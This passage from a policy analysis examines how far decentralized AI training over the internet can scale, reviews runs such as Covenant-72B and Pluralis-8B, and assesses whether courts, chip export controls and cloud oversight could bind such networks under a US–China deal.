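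Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if machines with such connections trained a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, with each machine both sending and receiving, one update takes:

2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. If each update took eight days, the run would take more than 5,000 years.

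### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which machines train separately for long stretches and only occasionally compare results. It repeats four steps:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own text for a fixed number of updates, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find out how far its copy has moved.
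4. The machines average these differences and apply the average to the shared model. This is the outer step, and the new shared model is the starting point for the next round.

The researchers got good results with up to 500 inner steps per round, which cuts communication by a factor of 500. That would reduce Epoch's 5,000 years to about ten.

The copies drift apart between rounds, so their average is a little worse than a model trained the ordinary way, and the gap grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a data center to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested this with close to 10,000 machines. *SPICE* (2026) describes an attempt to narrow the gap by having each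 machine exchange a smaller part of its model with more of the others.

Large companies can use the same methods between their own sites. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with a newer version of DiLoCo, and found no loss of quality compared with conventional training in tests on Gemma 4 models. But the links between those sites ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at least 30 times the speed of a home upload. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call such projects "distributed" because one company controls all the machines, and reserve "decentralised" for projects that pool computers from a community.

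### Sending smaller updates

Machines can also compress what they send. Covenant-72B used a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. It rounds each change to 2 bits and uses another 12 bits to record its position in the block. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

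Compression loses some information, but there is little evidence on how much this harms the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained with DiLoCo and simpler compression, is about as capable as a conventional model trained with similar compute around the same time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that SparseLoCo does better than uncompressed DiLoCo, but they didn't train a second 72-billion-parameter model in a data center for comparison.

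### Splitting the model

The methods described so far require every participant to have enough memory for the whole model, which rules out most home computers once a model has tens of billions of parameters. The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers. The first machine processes a piece of text and passes its results to a machine with the next layers, and so on through the last layer. The machines then pass corrections back in reverse order.

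This takes much more communication, because machines have to exchange data for every piece of text. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. At 100 megabits per second, sending the results from one layer to the next takes five seconds for a single text of about 4,000 tokens. If every layer were on a different machine, one trip through the model would take almost three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of trips.

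Pluralis, the startup Snewin works for, solves this by changing the model's design so that a much shorter list of numbers can describe the layers' results exactly. The sender transmits the short list and the receiver rebuilds the original, which cuts the five seconds to 0.05. Slow links also matter less for larger models. Doubling the width of a model's layers roughly doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the work each machine does, so the machines spend less of their time waiting.

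The measured losses in model quality are small so far. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way, and the model's error during training stayed close to that of the same model trained centrally. The loss in speed was larger, since the network processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a group of H100s in one place. A related method splits a long text between machines instead of splitting the model. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) used it to train an 800-million-parameter model over 300-megabit links and matched the quality of central training.

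### Generating attempts elsewhere

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than ordinary training. Distant machines download the current model, use it to attempt problems and send back their attempts as text. A central group of chips scores the attempts and updates the parameters. The distant machines' part, producing the attempts, often takes more than 90% of the running time, according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*.

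The attempts are only text, so they take up little space. The updated model is much larger, at 64 gigabytes for 32 billion parameters of two bytes each. To avoid waiting for it, the distant machines keep working with a copy that is a few updates old.

The startup Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model. INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and may not have improved on it. Kryś and colleagues cite a later benchmark comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse, but they can't tell whether the decentralized method caused this or whether the training had flaws that would also have occurred in a data center.

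Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

### The runs so far

These are the main attempts to train a model from scratch. The compute figures use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved partners, up to 112 H100s |
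| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved partners |
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis, September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | The public, with about 1,700 consumer GPUs |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | The public, about 17 participants at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | The public, 330 machines, plus Pluralis's own |
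| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | One company, with 48 rented A100s |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | Pluralis's community |

Several companies have claimed the largest run, often based on parameter count. Orion-100B has the most parameters of any run in the table but used about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the run as a test of whether the system works, which Macrocosmos stopped after about two days because of the cost. A common rule of thumb is to train on at least 20 tokens per parameter, which would have taken seven years at Orion's speed of 9,000 tokens per second. Another company, 0G, advertises training at 107 billion parameters, but it says it offers a framework for training, whereas Covenant-72B is a model that people can download.

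A large amount of compute doesn't guarantee a good model. Consilience used almost five times as much as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it got 24%, which is no better than guessing. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called the run a successful test of its network, Psyche, and said it would now concentrate on quality. The company then turned to adapting other developers' models. Hermes 4.3, the first model for public use that it adapted entirely on Psyche, is based on a 36-billion-parameter model by China's ByteDance.

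### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that strangers can train a useful model together. Anyone could join without approval, and the project paid participants through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. This created a temptation to send worthless updates and collect the reward.

A checking program called Gauntlet tested for this. It measured how well the model predicted a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. It also assigned each participant texts to train on, and penalized anyone whose update helped more with other texts, since that suggested copying. On average, about 24 participants were active in each round and Gauntlet accepted updates from 17. At least 70 took part over the run.

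Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on almost twice as many tokens. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several easier tests. *ImportAI 449* describes it as matching a model from 2023. That comparison may overstate how well the training method works, because the Covenant team had access to better web datasets than Meta did in 2023. Llama 2 also trailed the frontier when it came out in July 2023, so Covenant-72B was more than two and a half years behind the frontier.

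Anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Cruz prices at about $50 an hour. The accepted work alone would have cost around $1.6 million at that rate.

Participants probably also needed very fast connections, of the kind found in data centers rather than homes. Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. They probably meant megabytes, because each participant had to download up to 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each. That would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, but about 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second.

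The network also depended on a few people. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, calling it "decentralization theatre" and accusing its co-founder Jacob Steeves of trying to take control of the project. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Bittensor's currency fell 15%.

### Pluralis and home computers

Pluralis has gone further in using ordinary hardware. In its first public run, Node0, machines dropped out so often that some could average their updates with only a tenth of the others in their group. A later run, Pluralis-8B, kept going for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each new machine received the others' averages for 400 updates, then did trial work for another 100 before its results counted.

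Contributors still needed a 200-megabit connection. Only Pluralis's own machines did the averaging, because a home computer that vanished halfway through would have spoiled the result for everyone, and a Pluralis server decided who could join. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not truly decentralized. Results also had to go through central coordinating programs on their way from one machine to the next. In September, Pluralis-13B tested a design in which machines pass results directly to each other instead, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*

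The network was also small. Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which comes to 8.8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. About 22 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed in a data center could do the same.

### Epoch's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones, such as xAI's run for Grok 4. But decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing 5-fold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after about five and a half years, in 2031.

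Epoch doesn't expect slow connections to prevent this. It estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model with 64 times as much compute, and that communicating during training instead of between rounds would multiply that by four, allowing a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch doubts whether anyone can gather enough chips. Companies that can afford frontier training have no reason to do it over the internet, so that leaves small startups and their supporters. Epoch used two earlier projects to gauge how many machines such groups could attract.

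Folding@home asked volunteers to lend their computers for simulating proteins, and at its peak in 2020 it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the machines wasted none of that speed, the network could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the raw figure to AI, which is a very different kind of work. Training Pluralis-8B made use of only about 22% of its machines' peak speed. At that rate, Folding@home could have done about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 100 days, roughly what Sber used for GigaChat 4.

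Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will contribute to a network when they get paid. Mining machines can't train language models, but Epoch values them at about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) had earlier made a more optimistic comparison using electricity. Bitcoin drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, far more than any company's AI chips at the time. The two comparisons differ so much because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines. Money is the better guide, since a network's members would have to buy the chips.

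From these cases, Epoch concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough for the 20-fold annual growth to last three to six years. Even at that pace, they wouldn't catch up before 2030.

Epoch's forecast appears to overstate the speed of Covenant's network, which it puts at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 300 times slower than a frontier data center. Covenant's batch sizes and round times imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶. The lower figure is also consistent with Folding@home being 30 times faster than Covenant's network, while Epoch's figure is not. The gap between the largest network and a frontier data center was therefore probably closer to 4,000-fold than 300-fold.

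### What happened in 2026

Growth in 2026 fell well short of the trend. Twenty-fold growth from Consilience would have produced a run of almost 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³, less than a tenth of that, and it was already under way when Epoch made its forecast. None of the later runs in the table came close. The record grew about eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than Epoch's estimate for the frontier. The gap has therefore stopped closing for now.

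One year is a short test, and a single well-funded run could restore the trend. Pluralis and Macrocosmos also spent much of 2026 on a different problem, trying to make training work on smaller, cheaper machines, which could eventually bring in far more participants than Covenant's approach.

A two-party deal with a training ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would leave these groups plenty of room, because Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. Reaching the ceiling in 100 days would take about 290 participants of the size Covenant required, working at once, and would cost roughly $35 million. If DiLoCo's efficiency losses grow with the number of machines, as Epoch suggests, the model would be only as good as one trained in a data center with a third of the compute. Anyone with $35 million would do better to rent a cluster, unless a deal had made that impossible.

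## Can any government regulate a training network with no headquarters?

Some researchers fear that training over the internet will put AI development beyond the reach of any government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that when participants train a model as equals, there is "no single point of control that a regulator can target". Nobody seems to have built such a network yet. The main training runs so far have all depended on companies, named founders and ordinary commercial services. Many of these are in the United States, so a US–China deal could bind them through American law.

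### What a court could reach

The table covers four startups behind the main runs, and Gensyn, which runs a marketplace where people contribute computing power for AI.

| Startup | Known companies and offices | Founders | Investors and token bodies | Who supplies the computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, Inc., San Francisco | Vincent Weisser, Johannes Hagemann | Radical Ventures, Nvidia, Intel, Dell | Partners for early runs; now mostly chips the company manages |
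| Nous Research | New York | Karan Malhotra and others | Paradigm | Providers that Nous approves |
| Pluralis | – | Alexander Long | Union Square Ventures, CoinFund | The public, plus Pluralis's own machines |
| Gensyn | Gensyn, Inc., United States; Gensyn Limited, London | Ben Fielding, Harry Grieve | Andreessen Horowitz; Gensyn Foundation, Cayman Islands | Anyone who joins |
| Covenant AI | – | Sam Dare | Bittensor's token, until April 2026 | At least 70 participants with data center chips |

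Prime Intellect is the easiest to regulate. It announced a $130 million funding round that brought its total to more than $150 million, and a US securities filing from July 2026 records share sales to nine investors, according to edgar.tools' *Prime Intellect raises $82.5M in private equity offering* (2026). Kryś and colleagues had estimated a year earlier that the six most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million between them, less than Prime Intellect has now raised alone. Much of its business looks like that of any other cloud company. For example, Sacra describes a service that trains customers' models on chips Prime Intellect manages.

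Nous Research is further from that model but still has a gatekeeper. According to *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company would screen computing providers during the test phase and open the network to everyone later. One crypto investment firm, Paradigm, supplied almost all of a $50 million funding round in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025). Earlier rounds had raised $20 million from other investors. Malhotra told Fortune (2025) that such a large and democratic training run was possible only with cryptocurrency. If so, the network is also vulnerable through crypto exchanges, because participants who earn tokens usually need an exchange to turn them into the dollars that pay for chips, and governments already regulate the big exchanges.

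Gensyn spans three jurisdictions. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes the parent company as based in the United States, with a representative in London, while a foundation in the Cayman Islands launched the token sale in December 2025. A court could still find the people with power over the network, because token holders can vote on changes to it, and the crypto exchange Kraken lists 29.6% of the tokens as belonging to investors and 25% to the team. The company's records could also help, since it may collect the internet and crypto wallet addresses of people who use its forecasting app, and its policy allows it to share personal data with the authorities.

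A court might start with the equipment that Pluralis and Covenant AI used for training. Pluralis's own server controlled who could join its largest public run, so an order to switch it off would have stopped new machines from joining. Lidin and colleagues explain that Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company. Cloudflare could have closed those accounts or told investigators who paid for them.

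Covenant's quarrel with Bittensor, the crypto network that paid its participants, shows how much control a few people can have over a supposedly leaderless system. Three people held the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor. Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling that group, cutting off payments to Covenant's projects and shutting down their infrastructure, according to The Block. If that is accurate, a judge could have ordered Steeves to cut off the payments. Steeves didn't address the accusations, but he predicted that the dispute would lead to the first "headless" projects on Bittensor; these would be harder to regulate.

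### What courts have done about leaderless software

The best precedents come from cryptocurrency, where developers have often argued that nobody runs their software.

In 2021, the founders of bZeroX, which offered leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices, handed its software to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions by token vote. They had told members that this would prepare the business for new regulation. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the group, by then called Ooki DAO, in September 2022. Because the DAO had no address, the regulator delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. A federal judge in San Francisco had the regulator serve the two founders as well, then ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association and could therefore be sued. In June 2023, the judge fined the DAO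 about $644,000, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

A training network that governs itself by token vote could be sued in the same way. But nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, so the judge ruled by default, without a trial to test the regulator's argument. Ooki DAO had also broken an existing law against offering such bets without registering. No US law limits how large a model someone may train, so a deal that set a limit would need a matching law before any court could enforce it.

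Investors might be liable too. In November 2024, another federal judge in San Francisco allowed a private suit to proceed against Lido DAO, which runs a cryptocurrency service, and several venture capital firms that had bought its tokens. The judge found it plausible that the firms were general partners, which would make them liable for all of the DAO's debts. They included Paradigm, the main backer of Nous Research, and Andreessen Horowitz, the main backer of Gensyn. Nous Research and Gensyn are ordinary companies, which normally protect their shareholders from such claims, so the risk is greater for investors who also hold tokens and vote with them.

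Tornado Cash was much closer to a network that nobody controls. It hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments by mixing them together. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain, using programs that its developers gave up the power to change in 2020. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, saying that users had laundered more than $7 billion through it, some of it stolen by North Korean hackers. The programs kept running after the sanctions, although GitHub, the Microsoft site where the developers kept their code, removed it within a day. GitHub restored the code the next month, after the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish and discuss it.

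Six users challenged the sanctions and won on appeal in November 2024. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreign property, but the court held that the unchangeable programs weren't property because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

A published model is like those programs in that no court order can retrieve every copy. But while a model is being trained, somebody has to supply chips, pay the participants and decide which updates to accept, and a government can act against those people and their property. The ruling also concerned only the wording of a 1977 law, which Congress could change, and it didn't stop the Treasury from sanctioning individuals.

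Prosecutors also charged three Tornado Cash developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024, rejecting the defense that the software ran by itself. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. American authorities had also charged Roman Semenov but had not caught him.

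The threat of prison would deter the founders of a training network more than a fine on a DAO. However, both convictions depended on laws about handling money, and prosecutors had evidence that the developers knew criminals were using their service. Someone who helps train a general-purpose model for coding and tutoring would have a much better defense, unless a new law made the training itself a crime. Semenov's case shows that a founder in an uncooperative country can also avoid trial.

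### Would decentralized development be more dangerous?

Kryś and colleagues see three ways in which decentralized training could make AI harder to govern:

- Spread of dangerous capabilities. More groups could build advanced models, and they could keep publishing them after companies like Meta or Alibaba had stopped.
- Difficulty of shutting models down. A published model still needs specialized chips to serve many people, usually in data centers that a government can find. If a network of equals ran the model, there might be no obvious place to intervene.
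- Lack of oversight. Rules that apply above some amount of training compute work only if the authorities can see how much a project uses, and that is harder when many owners each supply a small part.

They don't conclude that governments should stop these projects, and they write that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized models stay far behind the frontier and defenses improve. They also see benefits. Hospitals or companies could help train a model on private data without handing the data over, and people could jointly own powerful AI instead of relying on a few large companies.

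A position paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, goes further. *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* argues that decentralized development would make frontier AI safer. Its fuller version is by the founder of Pluralis, who therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, makes roughly this case:

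1. The largest models would need so many contributors that companies would have to cooperate instead of racing each other.
2. Everyone could inspect the training data and methods, so it would be harder to hide a flaw or a deliberate bias.
3. Smaller countries could own part of a frontier model and help decide how it behaves. At present, most users live under rules for AI that somebody else's government made.
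4. No participant would ever hold the whole model, so nobody could take it away and strip out its safeguards without the others' consent.

The third argument is the most persuasive for countries outside a US–China deal. The first depends on networks gathering far more computing power than any company, but a frontier data center has thousands of times more than the largest network so far. The fourth depends on technology that Long describes as unfinished. Covenant-72B had no such protection, because every participant had a full copy of the model and the company published the weights for anyone to change.

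Long also concedes that decentralization creates a serious new danger, the "no-off problem". If a model existed only in pieces on thousands of machines, it would keep running as long as enough of them stayed online. Its owners would earn money from it, which would give them a reason to keep it running even after evidence that it was dangerous, and give new people a reason to join. A government could try to ruin a training run by joining and contributing bad updates, but Long expects this to fail if the network becomes good at checking everyone's work. The last resort might then be disrupting the communications links.

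The features that prevent people from stealing a model would therefore also prevent governments from stopping it. In today's networks, by contrast, a court could stop the training fairly easily, but once the weights are public, it is too late to stop people from using the model.

### Finding runs that nobody announces

Open networks are easy to find, because they have to advertise for participants. A group trying to evade a limit would keep quiet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, finds that distributed training could weaken rules that rely on spotting large computing clusters. It recommends several countermeasures:

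- Chip tracking would record who owns advanced chips as they pass from buyer to buyer. It would work best for new chips, since millions are already in use.
- Memory limits would require owners to register a cluster based on how much memory it has, as well as how fast it is. A low limit would catch more hidden projects, but also more universities and small businesses.
- Whistleblowing relies on engineers and suppliers who know about a project. Governments could protect them from retaliation and pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about fraud.
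- Forensic accounting would follow the money spent on chips, electricity and rented computing time. It would be hard to spend the $35 million or so that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the internet would take without leaving records.

Chip tracking and accounting look most useful against large projects. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of computing power and could share that information with each other and the government. The article warns that a shift toward reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

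Skeptics doubt that such controls will last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* adds that a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, and that strict rules could push development underground, as drug laws did with drugs. These objections are stronger against a low limit than a high one. Monitoring a few dozen buyers of huge numbers of chips is ordinary regulation, but extending that to every university and gaming café would be much more intrusive and probably wouldn't work.

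### If a network moves abroad

China's ban on Bitcoin mining shows what can happen when a government acts against the computers in a decentralized network. In early 2021, nearly half of the world's mining took place in China, according to University of Cambridge estimates. After Beijing cracked down that spring, the network's total computing power fell by about half. It recovered by the end of the year as miners moved to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and some carried on secretly in China.

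A US–China deal would close the two largest hosts of AI chips to a banned network, but the network could still use chips in other countries. A training run that reached 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days would need the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s, less than a tenth of a percent of the computing power in third countries. Moving the founders and investors would be harder than moving the training, because most would have to give up American customers, American funding and perhaps the right to go home. Volunteers already living in a third country would give up none of that, and only their own government could order them to stop.

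## Can control of chips and cloud services bind the outsiders?

The United States could keep most third countries from adding large amounts of AI computing power, because their developers depend on American-designed chips. It could do much less about chips they already own, and almost nothing about people who only run or adapt a published model. The American rules in force in late 2026 are designed to keep chips from Chinese companies, not to limit what a French or Korean developer trains, so Washington would have to redirect them to enforce a deal with Beijing.

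### From lithography machine to rented server

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Epoch AI notes that the most advanced of these machines come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers, which cloud companies buy and rent out.

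Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms or states control them that they can deny the product to others.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with power over it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands; United States, through parts |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Making and packaging the chip | TSMC | Taiwan; United States, through machines and software |
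| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | United States |

A supplier's home government often shares power over the supplier with Washington. For example, ASML's best machines use a light source that its subsidiary builds in San Diego.

### How American law applies to a factory in Taiwan

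A chip that travels from Taiwan to France never enters the United States. Washington claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and for decades concerned mainly military goods and satellites. In 2020, the first Trump administration used it to cut off Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from foreign factories. The rule now has many versions, which BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out in a table. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. Most versions apply some form of three tests:

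1. How the item was made. Either it comes directly from American technology or software, or it comes from a factory whose major equipment does.
2. What the item is. For AI chips, this mostly depends on performance.
3. Where the item is going, or who will use it.

TSMC's factories contain American machines, so its chips pass the first test no matter who designed them. For advanced AI chips, the third test now covers the whole world. A November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope in place, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development. If TSMC makes an AI chip for a Korean designer who sells it to a French company, American law applies to the sale.

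The seller needs a license only if Washington has restricted the country, the buyer or the use, and France faces no general restriction. To cut off French developers, the US government would have to change a list, but it wouldn't need a new legal power. Foreign companies have a strong reason to obey, because BIS can bar American firms from supplying them.

The rule still depends on what a factory knows about its customers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how Chinese firms used shell companies and intermediary designers to get around the controls, and how TSMC chips reached Huawei. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer is approved or someone shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a restricted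 country.

### From country tiers to a watch list

The Biden administration came closest to controlling third countries' computing power directly. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany, could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf states, faced a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. Approved data centers could exceed it.
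- China, Russia and other arms-embargoed states remained cut off.

According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant partly to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. It would not have enforced a low ceiling on training, because 50,000 H100s in one place, running at 40% of peak speed, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in six days and 10²⁶ in two months.

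Companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) argues that even the withdrawn rule showed other countries that Washington was willing and able to control their access to computing power.

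The replacement came in pieces. After a series of separate agreements, such as those with the Gulf states, BIS issued a broader rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Combined with earlier rules, it produces roughly this system:

| Where the chips are going | License for advanced AI chips, December 2026 |
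| --- | --- |
| France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea | Generally not needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Needed, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, UAE | Needed, except for listed buyers in the UAE |
| China | Needed; possible for some older chips, under conditions |
| Russia, Iran | Needed, with little chance of approval |
| Data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Needed |

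BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a high risk of diversion as the reason for naming the five countries in the second row. It also threatens import restrictions or harsher chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Operators can't escape the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because linked data centers count as one.

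American policy also promotes exports. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for selling complete packages of American chips, cloud services and models abroad. Egan's report, from the same month, argues for this approach. Partners would get computing power somewhat below the frontier, while the United States and its closest allies kept the largest training runs. Each sale would leave the buyer better equipped but more dependent on American replacements and support.

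The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds must be within 400 kilometers of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Location checks would help catch smugglers, but they can't show whether a chip in Lyon is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

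### What China could supply or withhold

Huawei is the obvious alternative for a country that can't buy from Nvidia, but it has little to sell. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which went on sale in 2022.

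Even that output depends partly on foreign memory. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half of the total use slower memory, and most of the rest use Samsung memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before American restrictions took effect in December 2024 or smuggled in later. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

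The shortage should ease later. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch puts Huawei's 2030 output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, but it might leave Huawei with a surplus to export.

Software holds Huawei back too. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. A developer in India or Brazil would probably get less help from Huawei.

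Beijing's other leverage is its control of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It restricted exports in 2025 in retaliation for American tariffs, and The Next Web reported that in May 2026 shipments were still about 50% below their earlier level. In October 2025, China announced a rule much like the American one, requiring a Chinese license for foreign-made goods that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended that rule a month later in a trade truce with Washington. Restricting rare earths could put real pressure on Germany, Japan or South Korea, whose carmakers need magnets, but it is a clumsy way to influence a single AI laboratory, which needs few of them.

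In October 2026, China also drafted controls on AI itself. AsiaOne reported that the commerce ministry's draft list covers 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to serve foreign users through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

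The draft would give Beijing a legal way to withhold Chinese AI systems from outsiders. But neither it nor Washington's controls restrict downloads of published weights, which is how most outsiders get AI systems.

### Why both powers would have to refuse

Denying chips to an outsider is a weakest-link good, like keeping a model secret, because one willing seller is enough. How much a seller matters depends on the size of the training run that the deal forbids. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, which gives these figures:

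| Training run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Share of chips already in third countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 33% | 4% |

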